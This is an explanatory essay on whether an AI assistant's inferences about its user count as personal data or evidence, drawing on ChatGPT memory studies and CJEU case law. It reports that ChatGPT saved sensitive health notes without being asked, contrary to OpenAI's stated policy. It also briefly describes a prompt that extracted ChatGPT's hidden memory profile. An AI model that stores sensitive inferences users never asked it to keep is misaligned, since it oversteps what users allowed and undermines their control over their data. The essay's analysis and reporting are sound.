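# The Legal and Ethical Status of an AI Assistant's Inferences About Its User

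## What an assistant infers about its user, and what the law might call it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It often makes inferences about its user, which are conclusions that the user did not state and that the assistant derived from other information. An inference may concern the user's health or politics, or the chance that they are planning a crime. Lawyers disagree about how to classify inferences. If an inference is personal data, the user has rights over it, and if it is evidence, a court can use it. It may also be neither, in which case neither data protection law nor evidence law applies to it.

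Two invented examples illustrate the problem. In the pregnancy example, a user asks an assistant over several weeks how much folic acid to take, how to cope with nausea at work, and how much notice an employer needs for parental leave. She never writes that she is pregnant, but the assistant concludes, with probability 0.85, that she is. In the invoice example, a user asks whether he can change the date on an invoice after the month has closed, how auditors choose which invoices to check, and whether two suppliers may share a bank account. The assistant concludes, with probability 0.9, that he is falsifying invoices.

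If the assistant's figures are reliable, a probability of 0.85 means that about 85 of every hundred users who typed the same things would be pregnant. The other fifteen might be trying to conceive or asking for a sister. Of a hundred users who asked the bookkeeping questions, the ten innocent ones might include a trainee auditor, a crime novelist and a bookkeeper trying to understand a colleague's fraud.

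### How a model comes to hold a conclusion

An assistant produces text using a language model, which learns from a very large body of writing by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). What people write next depends a good deal on who they are and what is happening to them. For example, folic acid, nausea and parental leave appear together mostly in writing by or about pregnant women, so a model predicts better if it learns this pattern, which nobody programs into it. Developers then train the model further to give helpful answers. The user's situation matters here too, because good advice on nausea remedies depends on whether the person taking them is pregnant.

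When a message arrives, the software turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention carries information between positions in the text, so that "nausea" in today's message can combine with "folic acid" in an earlier one. Another component transforms the numbers at each position. Both add their results to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a probability for every possible next token. If the model has inferred that the user is pregnant, that inference is at this stage a pattern in the numbers, and the sentence "she is pregnant" need not be written out anywhere.

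Researchers can sometimes find such a pattern. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that small sets of neurons (single numbers inside a layer) encode the state, which is the unspoken middle step, and that altering them could change the answer. The evidence is weaker for facts about the user. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that simple classifiers could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's internal numbers with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences in the conversation, without a language model, does about as well. The published accuracies therefore don't establish whether the model represents its user at all.

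It is much better established that models can draw correct conclusions about people when asked, as the research reviewed in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) shows. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), predictions of a person's politics improved substantially when the researchers pooled the model's judgements on several of that person's texts. An assistant that sees months of one user's questions is well placed to combine evidence in this way.

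### Stated, observed and inferred data

Stated data are what a user says, observed data are what a system records the user doing, and inferred data are what the system concludes from either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, uses nearly the same division in its guidelines on targeted advertising, with "provided" in place of "stated". Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on targeting of social media users* describes observed data as data a person provides by using a service or device. In the pregnancy example, the text of the user's questions is stated data. Her returning to the subject four times, always before seven in the morning, is observed data, and the conclusion that she is pregnant is inferred data.

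The line between stating and inferring is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Questions about the guidelines on the targeting of social media users*, a response to the board's consultation, describes a user who says that he is 18 and lives in Barcelona, and who then receives advertising for the University of Barcelona. He stated both facts, but the platform may have inferred something by combining them. One workable test is to call a conclusion an inference if it could be false while everything the user said and did remains true. His age and city follow directly from what he said, but the conclusion that he is looking for a university could be wrong, so it is an inference. By the same test, a woman who writes "my baby is due in May" has as good as stated that she is pregnant, but a woman who asks about folic acid has not.

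A person generally knows what she has typed, but she may not know that a system has inferred anything from it. She cannot deny an inference she does not know about, and deleting her words does not necessarily delete the inference.

### Where an inference can sit

An inference can exist in the model's working (its internal computation and any reasoning it writes out before answering), a reply, a stored memory, a safety score, or all of these at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats "inferred", "generated" and "remembered" as separate states of information because each raises different questions about accuracy, legal basis and retention.

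The internal computation is short-lived. A provider may save some of it, known as key-value states, to avoid processing the same opening text twice. For developers who build products on its models, OpenAI typically keeps these states for between a few minutes and about a day, depending on the model and the settings. The states are arrays of numbers, and reading a conclusion from them requires a decoding method. Their short life protects the user less than one might expect, because anyone who has the conversation and the model can run the model on the conversation again and get much the same numbers.

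Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In the invoice example, that reasoning might include a line such as "these questions look like someone covering up false invoices". The user will not normally see the original line. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the raw reasoning stays hidden and generally drops out between turns of the conversation, though developers can request a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, says that the developer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The reply also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's program sends back with the next message. A firm that builds a bookkeeping product on Claude could therefore have an accusation against one of its customers on its own servers without being able to read it.

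Once the assistant writes "since you are pregnant, ask your midwife before taking anything for the nausea", the inference is part of the conversation. The user can read it, and so can anyone who gets into her account. Some of the provider's staff may be able to read it too. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations. The reply is stored with the conversation, and the provider may keep both after the user deletes the chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of 30 days for clearing a deleted chat from its back-end systems, but allows up to two years if automated checks have flagged the chat as breaking its rules. Christakis notes that Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even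 if the user deletes her activity.

A stored memory is a note about the user, such as "User is pregnant," that an assistant keeps and reads in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the model can use a saved memory whenever it seems relevant. Saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a chat does not delete the memory that came from it. The user has to delete both, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 more days. The user can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it is incomplete.

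A safety score is the output of an automated check that rates a conversation for signs of prohibited or dangerous conduct. The 0.9 in the invoice example could be such a score. The provider's safety staff can consult the score, but the user ordinarily cannot. Anthropic keeps the scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, so a score may outlast the chat it rates. Unlike the other forms, a score is about a text. A person reading it may move from "this conversation resembles invoice fraud" to "this man is falsifying invoices" without noticing that the second claim requires a further inference.

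### Personal data, evidence or neither

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For an assistant, this is usually the provider. If the conclusion in the pregnancy example is personal data, the provider needs a lawful ground for holding it, must be open with the user about how it uses it, and may not keep it longer than the purpose requires. The user can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the record erased.

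Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special category data, meaning personal data that reveal matters such as health, sexual orientation, religion or political opinion. A controller may not process them unless an exception applies, the best known being explicit consent. Pregnancy is a matter of health, so whether Article 9 covers an unconfirmed guess that a user is pregnant depends on whether the guess "reveals" anything. The law firm Bird & Bird reads the European guidelines to mean that a platform does not come under Article 9 merely because it holds data that would allow such an inference, as long as it does not draw the inference and takes steps to prevent it. Article 9 does not list suspected fraud, though a separate article restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences.

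Rights that legislators designed for records are hard to apply to probabilities. Suppose the user is not pregnant and demands a correction. The provider could answer that it recorded a probability of 0.85, that this was a reasonable estimate from her questions, and that it allowed for a 15 percent chance that she was not pregnant. She could answer that the note is about her as an individual and leads the assistant to treat her as pregnant when she is not. Both have a point, and the word "accurate" does not settle which of them the law should prefer.

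If the assistant's conclusion is offered as evidence, a court must decide whether it may consider the conclusion at all (admissibility) and whether the evidence it admits is enough to meet the standard of proof (sufficiency). A prosecutor in the invoice example would probably want the user's questions first, since those are his own words. The assistant's 0.9 is a machine's opinion of those words, and a court could well admit the questions and exclude the opinion. If it admitted both, it would still have to decide how much weight to give the number. Taken at face value, 0.9 exceeds the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil claim and leaves a one-in-ten doubt in a criminal trial, but it is far from obvious that a court may compare a program's figure with a legal standard in that way. An inference can also affect a case without being used in court, because police who receive it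 as a tip may find the false invoices themselves and no longer need the 0.9.

Finally, the conclusion may be neither personal data nor evidence. A pharmacist who sells folic acid may well suspect that the customer is pregnant, and no one thinks she has to tell the customer so. The case for treating an assistant's temporary computation the same way is fairly strong, but it weakens as the conclusion becomes more durable, because a program can store its guess, copy it and apply it to the same person years later. With this status, no court can hold the conclusion against the user, but she has no right to see it or have it removed, and it can keep shaping the answers she gets.

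An assistant's note about its user can be both personal data and evidence. Data protection law governs what an organisation may do with information it holds, and the law of evidence governs what a court may do with information a party presents to it. If a note reads "user appears to be falsifying invoices", the user might obtain it from the provider under the GDPR, and a prosecutor might obtain it by court order and offer it at trial. The two bodies of law can conflict, for instance when the user asks the provider to erase a note that a court wants preserved. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats where the law requires it or a dispute is pending, and a request for erasure may have to wait until the case is over.

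## ChatGPT's stored memories as a record of inferences

Most public evidence of what AI assistants write down about their users comes from ChatGPT. Users who request their data from OpenAI receive their conversations, which include the notes ChatGPT saved. Researchers can therefore compare a note with the words that led to it and see how far it goes beyond them.

### How ChatGPT writes and reuses a memory

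A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a memory feature has to save text and show it to the model again later. In ChatGPT's original design, every conversation opened with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. Part of it described a tool called "bio". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that the model saved a note by sending a message to this tool, and that the text then appeared in the system prompt of later conversations.

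In the pregnancy example, the model would answer the question about folic acid and also send the tool a sentence such as "User is pregnant," without the probability of 0.85. The software would store the sentence with her account. If she asked for a dinner recipe weeks later, the software would place the note ahead of her question, and the model would leave out unpasteurised cheese. Most of the notes that researchers have published are unqualified statements, and their wording rarely shows whether the user stated the information or the model inferred it.

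In April 2025 OpenAI added a second mechanism, which it calls dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that writes notes from many past conversations without needing a cue such as "remember that". OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* calls the results "insights ChatGPT gathers". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that from January 2026 paying users could see which past chats had contributed to an answer.

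A larger redesign followed on June 4, 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works* calls it Dreaming V3 and says it was meant to fix saved notes that went out of date or contradicted each other. ChatGPT now keeps revising a general picture of the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the summary that users see, which has headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can switch back to the old list of separate notes where OpenAI offers the choice.

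The redesign makes inference a routine part of updating memories. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July, which the system later changes to record that he went. He may never have said that he went. If he cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the new note is a false inference from accurate information he gave ChatGPT.

The controls change what ChatGPT mentions more readily than what it stores. OpenAI explains that "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a detail but leaves its source in place. A user who chooses it for her pregnancy may stop seeing the subject in replies, but the chats from which ChatGPT inferred the pregnancy remain. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new notes from them if she turns memory back on.

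### The memories of 80 users

The most detailed study of these notes is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, published in February 2026. Dash, Wu and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. They used their right under the GDPR to obtain a copy of their data, and then donated it.

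The researchers searched the files for the message that the bio tool returns after updating a memory, then traced back to the note itself and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users, across 1,058 conversations.

To find out who initiated each memory, they searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". They found such a request in 84 cases, or 4 percent, and attributed the other 96 percent to ChatGPT. They would have missed requests worded differently, so ChatGPT's true share may be a little lower. But OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, which does not fit most of the notes in this sample. The 96 percent is only the share of memories that ChatGPT initiated, not the share that it inferred, because ChatGPT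 often saves, unasked, something the user stated outright.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and had it label every note. It labeled 28 percent of the notes as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing special category data. Ninety-one percent of participants had at least one note with personal data, and 35 percent had at least one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT does not save sensitive details such as health unless the user asks. But 7 percent of the 2,050 notes is about 144, and users made only 84 requests to save anything, so if the labels are right, ChatGPT saved at least about 60 sensitive notes without being asked.

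The labels are somewhat unreliable, however. When two of the researchers labeled 100 notes by hand, their labels matched each other's 88 percent of the time and GPT-4o's only 74 percent of the time. The GDPR's definition of personal data is also so broad that a lawyer might count far more than 28 percent of the notes as personal data, depending on how the Court of Justice interprets it.

The study also found that 52 percent of the notes contain psychological information. The researchers used seven categories from psychology, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. Agreement between the researchers and the model was much higher here, at 93 percent. Examples include a note that a user has been lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user fears failure in career decisions. But 73 percent of the psychological notes fell under "desires", which covers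 preferences as well as wishes and goals, so a liking for short answers could count. Notes recording an emotion made up 14 percent of the psychological notes, or about 7 percent of all the notes.

### What "grounded" measures

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories are "directly grounded" in what the user had said. For each memory, they calculated the fraction of its words that also occur in the user's side of the record. The average was 47 percent when they compared a memory with only the message that triggered it, 63 percent when they added the user's earlier messages in the same conversation, and 70 percent when they also added earlier memories from that conversation. It reached 84 percent only when they added the rest of the user's history and all earlier memories. ChatGPT wrote those earlier memories, so a mistaken memory can make a later one appear better grounded.

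The share of a note's words that appear in the user's messages also doesn't measure whether the note is true. Suppose a user who is not pregnant writes "my sister is pregnant" and ChatGPT saves "User is pregnant". The note is false, but two of its three words appear in her message, an overlap of 67 percent. If another user is pregnant and has asked only about folic acid and nausea, the same note would be true but could score much lower.

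In a second test, which comes closer to the question, the researchers had GPT-4o read each note against the user's history and rate how well it followed. GPT-4o judged 77 percent of the notes to be directly stated or a fair paraphrase, 14 percent to be logical inferences, 5 percent weakly supported and 4 percent unsupported. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy through the day, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy by adjusting his diet, which GPT-4o rated a logical inference. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and GPT-4o rated the note "User likes Nirvana" weakly supported. Both notes could be false even if the messages are true, so both are inferences. The logical inferences and weakly supported notes total about 390, or six for each user who had any.

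Some of the notes that GPT-4o rated low may be correct. It rated a note of a user's name as unsupported because the user had not typed the name, but the name was probably in an uploaded file, and GPT-4o did not see the files. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently an invented character, a more interesting occupation. ChatGPT saved the new occupation, and GPT-4o rated that note as weakly supported.

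Both tests compare the notes only with the conversations, so they don't show how many of the 390 inferences were true of the participants. A user may have been writing fiction, asking for a friend, or lying. The results do show that outright invention is uncommon in these notes.

Dash and colleagues also tested how much more ChatGPT could have written down. They trained open, downloadable models to imitate its note-taking and had them write a note for every message in the sample. The share of notes containing personal data rose from 28 percent to between 32 and 35 percent. The same models could reword a message before the user sent it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a general question about strategies for quitting. In a small test on 36 messages, GPT-4o judged nearly all the rewordings to reveal less about the user. Rewording protects a person who writes about herself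 in the first person, but it does little for the user in the pregnancy example, because her questions were already general and the conclusion came from combining them.

### A larger collection

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a similar analysis, which he describes as a first pass, of about 1,200 donated histories. Of these, 766 contained at least one memory, and together they held 12,112 notes. He had GPT-5 label each note in nine respects, including whether the user had stated the content or ChatGPT had inferred it. A lawyer would want that distinction, but he published no totals for it, so the 14 and 5 percent from the smaller study remain the best available estimate of how many notes are inferences.

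Both studies found few signs that users had asked ChatGPT to save the notes. Garimella found signs of a request in 0.6 percent of them, compared with 4 percent in the smaller study. The figures may differ because the smaller study searched users' messages for particular words, while Garimella relied on a model's labels.

About 65 percent of his notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. However, 23 contained medical details, and those he checked included drug names and doses. Two contained working credentials that users had pasted in to get help. He also found 703 notes, from 205 users, that identify someone other than the user, such as a spouse, a child or a colleague. Those people have no account through which they could see or correct what ChatGPT has written about them.

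Notes that are harmless on their own can support an inference when someone reads them together. In Garimella's hypothetical example, one memory says the user is from Berlin, another that he is a senior data engineer at SAP, and a third that his wife Maria is expecting their second child. A stranger with all three could probably find him on LinkedIn. Among the 577 users who had at least three memories, Garimella's analysis rated 83 percent at medium risk of being identified this way and 13 people at high risk. These ratings are a model's judgements too, and Garimella did not test them by trying to identify anyone.

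### The profile that Willison obtained

Both studies worked from separate notes, while Willison obtained something closer to a profile. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), he says he first noticed the new chat-history feature when he uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, it answered that he had mentioned the place before.

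Willison then used another user's prompt, which asked ChatGPT to print everything under four headings in its instructions. The reply ran to many paragraphs. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his past conversations and inserted it into each new one.

The profile mixed all three kinds of data. Willison had stated his town, while his account's age (237 weeks) and average message length were observed. ChatGPT inferred much of the rest, including that he was an avid birdwatcher, had strong expertise in database design, and expected practical content beneath a playful tone. Willison thought the summary largely fair, though he said he had interests other than pelicans.

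One line of the profile rated 30 of Willison's last 121 messages (25 percent) as "good interaction quality" and nine (7 percent) as "bad". Nothing in the profile explains the scale. A bad rating might mean that the user was rude, that ChatGPT answered poorly, or that the exchange ended in frustration, and only the first would be a judgement about Willison. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the passage a month later. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, he accepted that such profiles would sometimes be wrong but still saw in them the start of "intimate surveillance".

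One reader who tried the prompt wrote below Schneier's post that several dates in his profile were wrong, one of them by a year. He then asked ChatGPT what it could infer from the profile. It correctly inferred that he had a libertarian streak, wrongly inferred that he had a long attention span, and scored him on a five-factor personality scale. By mid-July another reader found that ChatGPT refused to print the sections because they came from internal notes. The summary page that OpenAI introduced in 2026 lets users see some of this information again, in a form OpenAI chose.

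### How often inferred traits are correct

To check whether an inference is true, researchers need texts by writers whose traits they already know. Staab and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 by showing that a language model could often infer a writer's personal attributes from online comments that did not state them. The model works from clues in the text, so the writer need not have appeared in its training data.

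*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when open models were asked to infer attributes such as age, gender and location from a person's writing, their answers matched the labels about half the time. That accuracy would be no better than random guessing for gender, but impressive for a person's home town, where there are thousands of possible answers. An average over several attributes hides this difference, so a user cannot rely on it to judge how far to trust a particular note about her.

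The figure also depends on the texts used. Two of Yan and colleagues' three collections consist of invented comments or profiles, which may contain more or fewer clues than ordinary writing. The models they tested, from Llama 2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than those behind today's leading assistants. An assistant also sees far more of one person's writing than a set of comments, and the research on political alignment found that pooling a person's texts improves the prediction. For a current assistant with months of conversation, 50 percent is more likely to be too low than too high, but no one has published a measurement that would test this.

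Yan and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent such inferences. Their method rewrites the words that contribute most to the model's guess, then adds a short string of text that makes an open model likely to refuse. The model's accuracy fell below 5 percent. The method suits someone who posts in public and fears that strangers will profile her, but it is less useful to someone talking to an assistant, because she wants the model to answer.

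OpenAI's own tests measure whether ChatGPT's replies make proper use of what the user told it earlier and allow for the time that has passed. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent between 2025 and 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. These tests would not reveal that a conclusion about the user was wrong from the start. An assistant that applied the note "User is pregnant" to a woman who is not pregnant could still do well on recall.

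### Uses beyond the reply

ChatGPT may use a remembered detail, such as a diet or a location, when it writes a web search query. If the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may also use remembered information to train its models.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a separate set of notes called "safety summaries", which a specially trained model writes when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT reads them in later conversations if a serious concern arises, and may then withhold details that it would otherwise give. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and does not count them as memory. Turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations in this way.

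In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. An average this high could still include many bad errors. If five summaries in six were perfect and the sixth received the lowest mark, 1, the average would be about 4.33. The number of bad errors matters more than the average when a note suggests that someone may be dangerous.

Advertising is the newest use of stored memories. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on its Free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that if a user has both memory and ad personalisation on, ChatGPT may both use and save memories when it selects an ad. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number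 of views and clicks, and never see chats or memories. Users can switch ad personalisation off.

OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This rule would keep an ad for prams away from a user's questions about folic acid, but it does not clearly prevent OpenAI from using the inference that she is pregnant to choose the ad she sees beside a chat about furniture.

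The ad system also relies on an inference about age. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. Where it offers age prediction, it estimates this from the user's stated age, usual hours of use and general topics of conversation, among other signals. A wrong estimate may expose a teenager to ads, while its only effect on an adult in this context is to remove them.

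OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21, 2026, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) had announced their arrival in 31 European countries that August. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A user in Berlin may therefore see an ad that matches the question she has just asked, while a user in Chicago may see one that ChatGPT chose partly from what it had inferred about her months before.

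## Two EU judgments on whether an assessment of a person is personal data

A user in Berlin who finds "User is pregnant" among her ChatGPT memories has GDPR rights over the note only if it is personal data. OpenAI can identify her through her account, so the harder question is whether someone else's conclusion about her "relates to" her, as the definition requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, considered such conclusions in 2014 and 2017 and reached different results. Both cases arose under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, but the GDPR, which replaced it, defines personal data in nearly the same words.

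### The immigration file

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) concerned three people who had applied to live in the Netherlands. The immigration service refused YS a permit, and granted permits to M and S without giving reasons. All three wanted to read the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer explains the reasons for a draft decision. A minute records details such as the applicant's name, nationality, religion and statements, and lists the relevant legal provisions. It ends with a "legal analysis" that applies those provisions to the applicant. The analysis can run from a few sentences to several pages, and longer ones discuss whether the applicant's statements are credible.

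Until July 2009 the service gave applicants the minute if they asked. It stopped because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers had begun to put less of their discussion in writing. Applicants then received only a summary of the personal data in the minute.

The Court held that the facts about an applicant are personal data, including any that appear in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself is not. It said the analysis is, at most, information about how the authority assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation. The Court also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, and that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. Access to the analysis would give him a right to see government documents, which the directive was not meant to provide.

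Panopticon's *Legal analysis of individual's situation is not their personal data* (2013) reported that Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston had reached the same result in the independent opinion she gave the Court before it ruled. She used the example of a person's weight. A figure in kilograms is personal data, and she accepted that a description such as "obese" might be too, but she did not think the steps of reasoning that lead to "obese" were. The judges did not repeat the example, though it fits an AI assistant better than anything in their own reasoning.

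### The exam script

Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script. The Data Protection Commissioner declined to investigate his complaint, and three Irish courts ruled against him before the Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

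In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both personal data. The definition of personal data covers "any information" relating to a person, which includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. Information relates to a person if it is linked to them "by reason of its content, purpose or effect".

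Any one of the three is enough. Information relates to a person by content if it is about her, and by purpose if someone uses it to evaluate her or to decide how to treat her. It relates to her by effect if its use is likely to affect her rights or interests. The EU's data protection authorities had proposed a very similar test in 2007. One of their examples was a taxi company that tracks its cars so it can send the nearest one to each customer. The location data is about the cars, and the company collects it to improve its service, but the company could also use it to monitor its drivers, so the data relates to the drivers by effect.

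Nowak's answers related to him on all three grounds. They showed what he knew, the institute collected them to evaluate him, and the result could decide whether he entered the profession. The examiner's comments also related to him, because they recorded an opinion of his performance and could have the same consequences for him. They were also information about the examiner, but this didn't change the outcome, because the same words can be personal data about two people. EU Law Analysis (2017) considered the ruling on comments the more significant part of the judgment for academics, who write many such comments.

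### Whether the judgments can be reconciled

In both a case officer's analysis and an examiner's comments, someone with authority over a person measures what he has submitted against a standard and writes down the result. The Court reasoned differently in the two cases, however. In *YS* it supported its conclusion by pointing out that a right to correct the analysis would make little sense, but in *Nowak* it said that whether something is personal data cannot depend on the rights that would follow.

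The judges nevertheless seem to have thought the rulings compatible. Three of the five who decided *Nowak* had also sat in *YS*, including the judge responsible for drafting both judgments, and the court cited *YS* as a contrasting case without overruling it. The court distinguished the cases on the ground that an exam script and its comments can be checked for accuracy, since the institute might, for example, have mixed up two candidates' scripts. This is not entirely convincing, because an immigration officer can also mix up two files.

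A better distinction is what each text is about. An examiner who writes "does not understand depreciation" is describing the candidate. An officer who writes that a person facing a real risk of torture qualifies for a permit, and that this applicant therefore qualifies, is mostly describing the law. The distinction is harder to apply to the officer's views on credibility, since "his account of the journey is not believable" is an opinion about the applicant. But according to *YS*, a legal analysis may contain personal data, and a court could treat that sentence as such.

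Commentators have drawn very different conclusions. Bloomberg Law's *The European Court of Justice's Key Decision Endorsing a Narrow Definition* treated *YS* as narrowing the concept of personal data in general. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova thought in 2018 that the concept had instead become so broad that data protection law would soon apply to almost everything and become impossible to enforce. In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt doubted that calling an inference personal data would give people much control over it, so they proposed a new right.

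Later case law favours the broad reading. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the Court said that personal data include information produced by processing a person's data, and gave an assessment of creditworthiness as an example. An assistant's conclusion that a user is pregnant is also produced by processing her data. After the CRIF case, *YS* looks like an exception for legal analysis and perhaps for similar reasoning.

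### Opinions, codes and trained models

In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court again considered whether opinions are personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision that affected them. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list that matched codes to names. Several shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive comments.

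The Court held that a person's opinions relate to that person because they express that person's thinking, and that no further analysis of content, purpose or effect is necessary. The views a user types into an assistant therefore relate to the user. The *Nowak* test still applies to the assistant's conclusions, because an assistant is not a person to whom an opinion could relate as its author.

The Court also held that information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The coded comments were personal data for the SRB, which kept the list, but might not be for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them. However, the SRB's duty to inform commenters about the recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

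Suppose a provider removes the account details from a thousand stored memories and sends them to a contractor for quality checks. "User is pregnant" would probably not be personal data for the contractor. A note that gives the user's city, employer and wife's first name might well be personal data, since the contractor could use those details to search for the user. The provider can identify both users, so it owes both the full set of data protection duties.

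The European Data Protection Board considered the separate question of whether a trained model contains personal data in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. The board rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from the model or that the model would reveal the data in answer to ordinary questions. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

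The opinion concerns the people whose data a developer used for training. A conversation does not change the model's parameters, so the conclusion that a user is pregnant does not enter the model while she is chatting. It could enter a new model later if the provider trains one on her conversations or saved memories. If a stranger could then learn of her pregnancy from that model, the provider could not call the model anonymous.

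### The pregnancy example

A stored memory is the clearest case. The note "User is pregnant" meets the *Nowak* test in all three ways, because it is about the user, ChatGPT keeps it to tailor its answers to her, and it affects the advice she gets. It would meet the test even if it were false, just as an examiner's mistaken comment still relates to the candidate.

A reply that begins "since you are pregnant" is also about her. A more cautious assistant might give only general advice, such as "ask a midwife or doctor before taking anything for nausea". This sentence arguably relates to her by effect, since the assistant chose it because of what it had concluded. Whether it does matters little in practice, because the provider stores the reply in her conversation under her account and would normally have to include it in any copy of her data.

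A safety score rates a text, but it can still relate to the person who wrote the text. The Court held that examiners' comments, which also rate a text, relate to its writer. Suppose the user asks how many anti-nausea tablets she can take in a day, and an automated check scores the conversation 0.3 for risk of self-harm. The score does not mention pregnancy or describe her, but it relates to her by purpose, because the provider produced it to decide how to treat her, and by effect, because a higher score might have led the provider to restrict its answers.

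The model's internal computation is harder to classify. The key-value states, which a provider may hold for some hours, are probably personal data because they are a transformed copy of what the user wrote. It is less certain that the conclusion "pregnant" exists in them as a separate item of information. The board's approach to trained models suggests that this depends on how easily someone could extract it. A provider has a good argument that no such item exists if it only uses the states to compute the next token, but not if it runs a classifier on them to find pregnant users and show them ads for prams. In practice, a right of access would rarely help, because the GDPR gives a provider a month to respond and the states will be gone by then.

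### Written reasoning

The reasoning that many models write before they answer is even harder to classify, because it resembles both the Dutch minute and the examiner's comments. In the pregnancy example, it might read: "The user has asked about folic acid, nausea and parental leave. She is probably pregnant. Some nausea remedies are unsuitable in pregnancy. I should suggest that she ask a midwife."

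A provider could compare the whole passage to the minute, because the model writes the passage to prepare its answer and the user does not normally see it. The immigration service worried that officers would write less if applicants could read the minute. Similarly, if users could obtain a model's reasoning, a developer might train its models to write less reasoning, or blander reasoning, and the developer's own safety staff would then have less to inspect.

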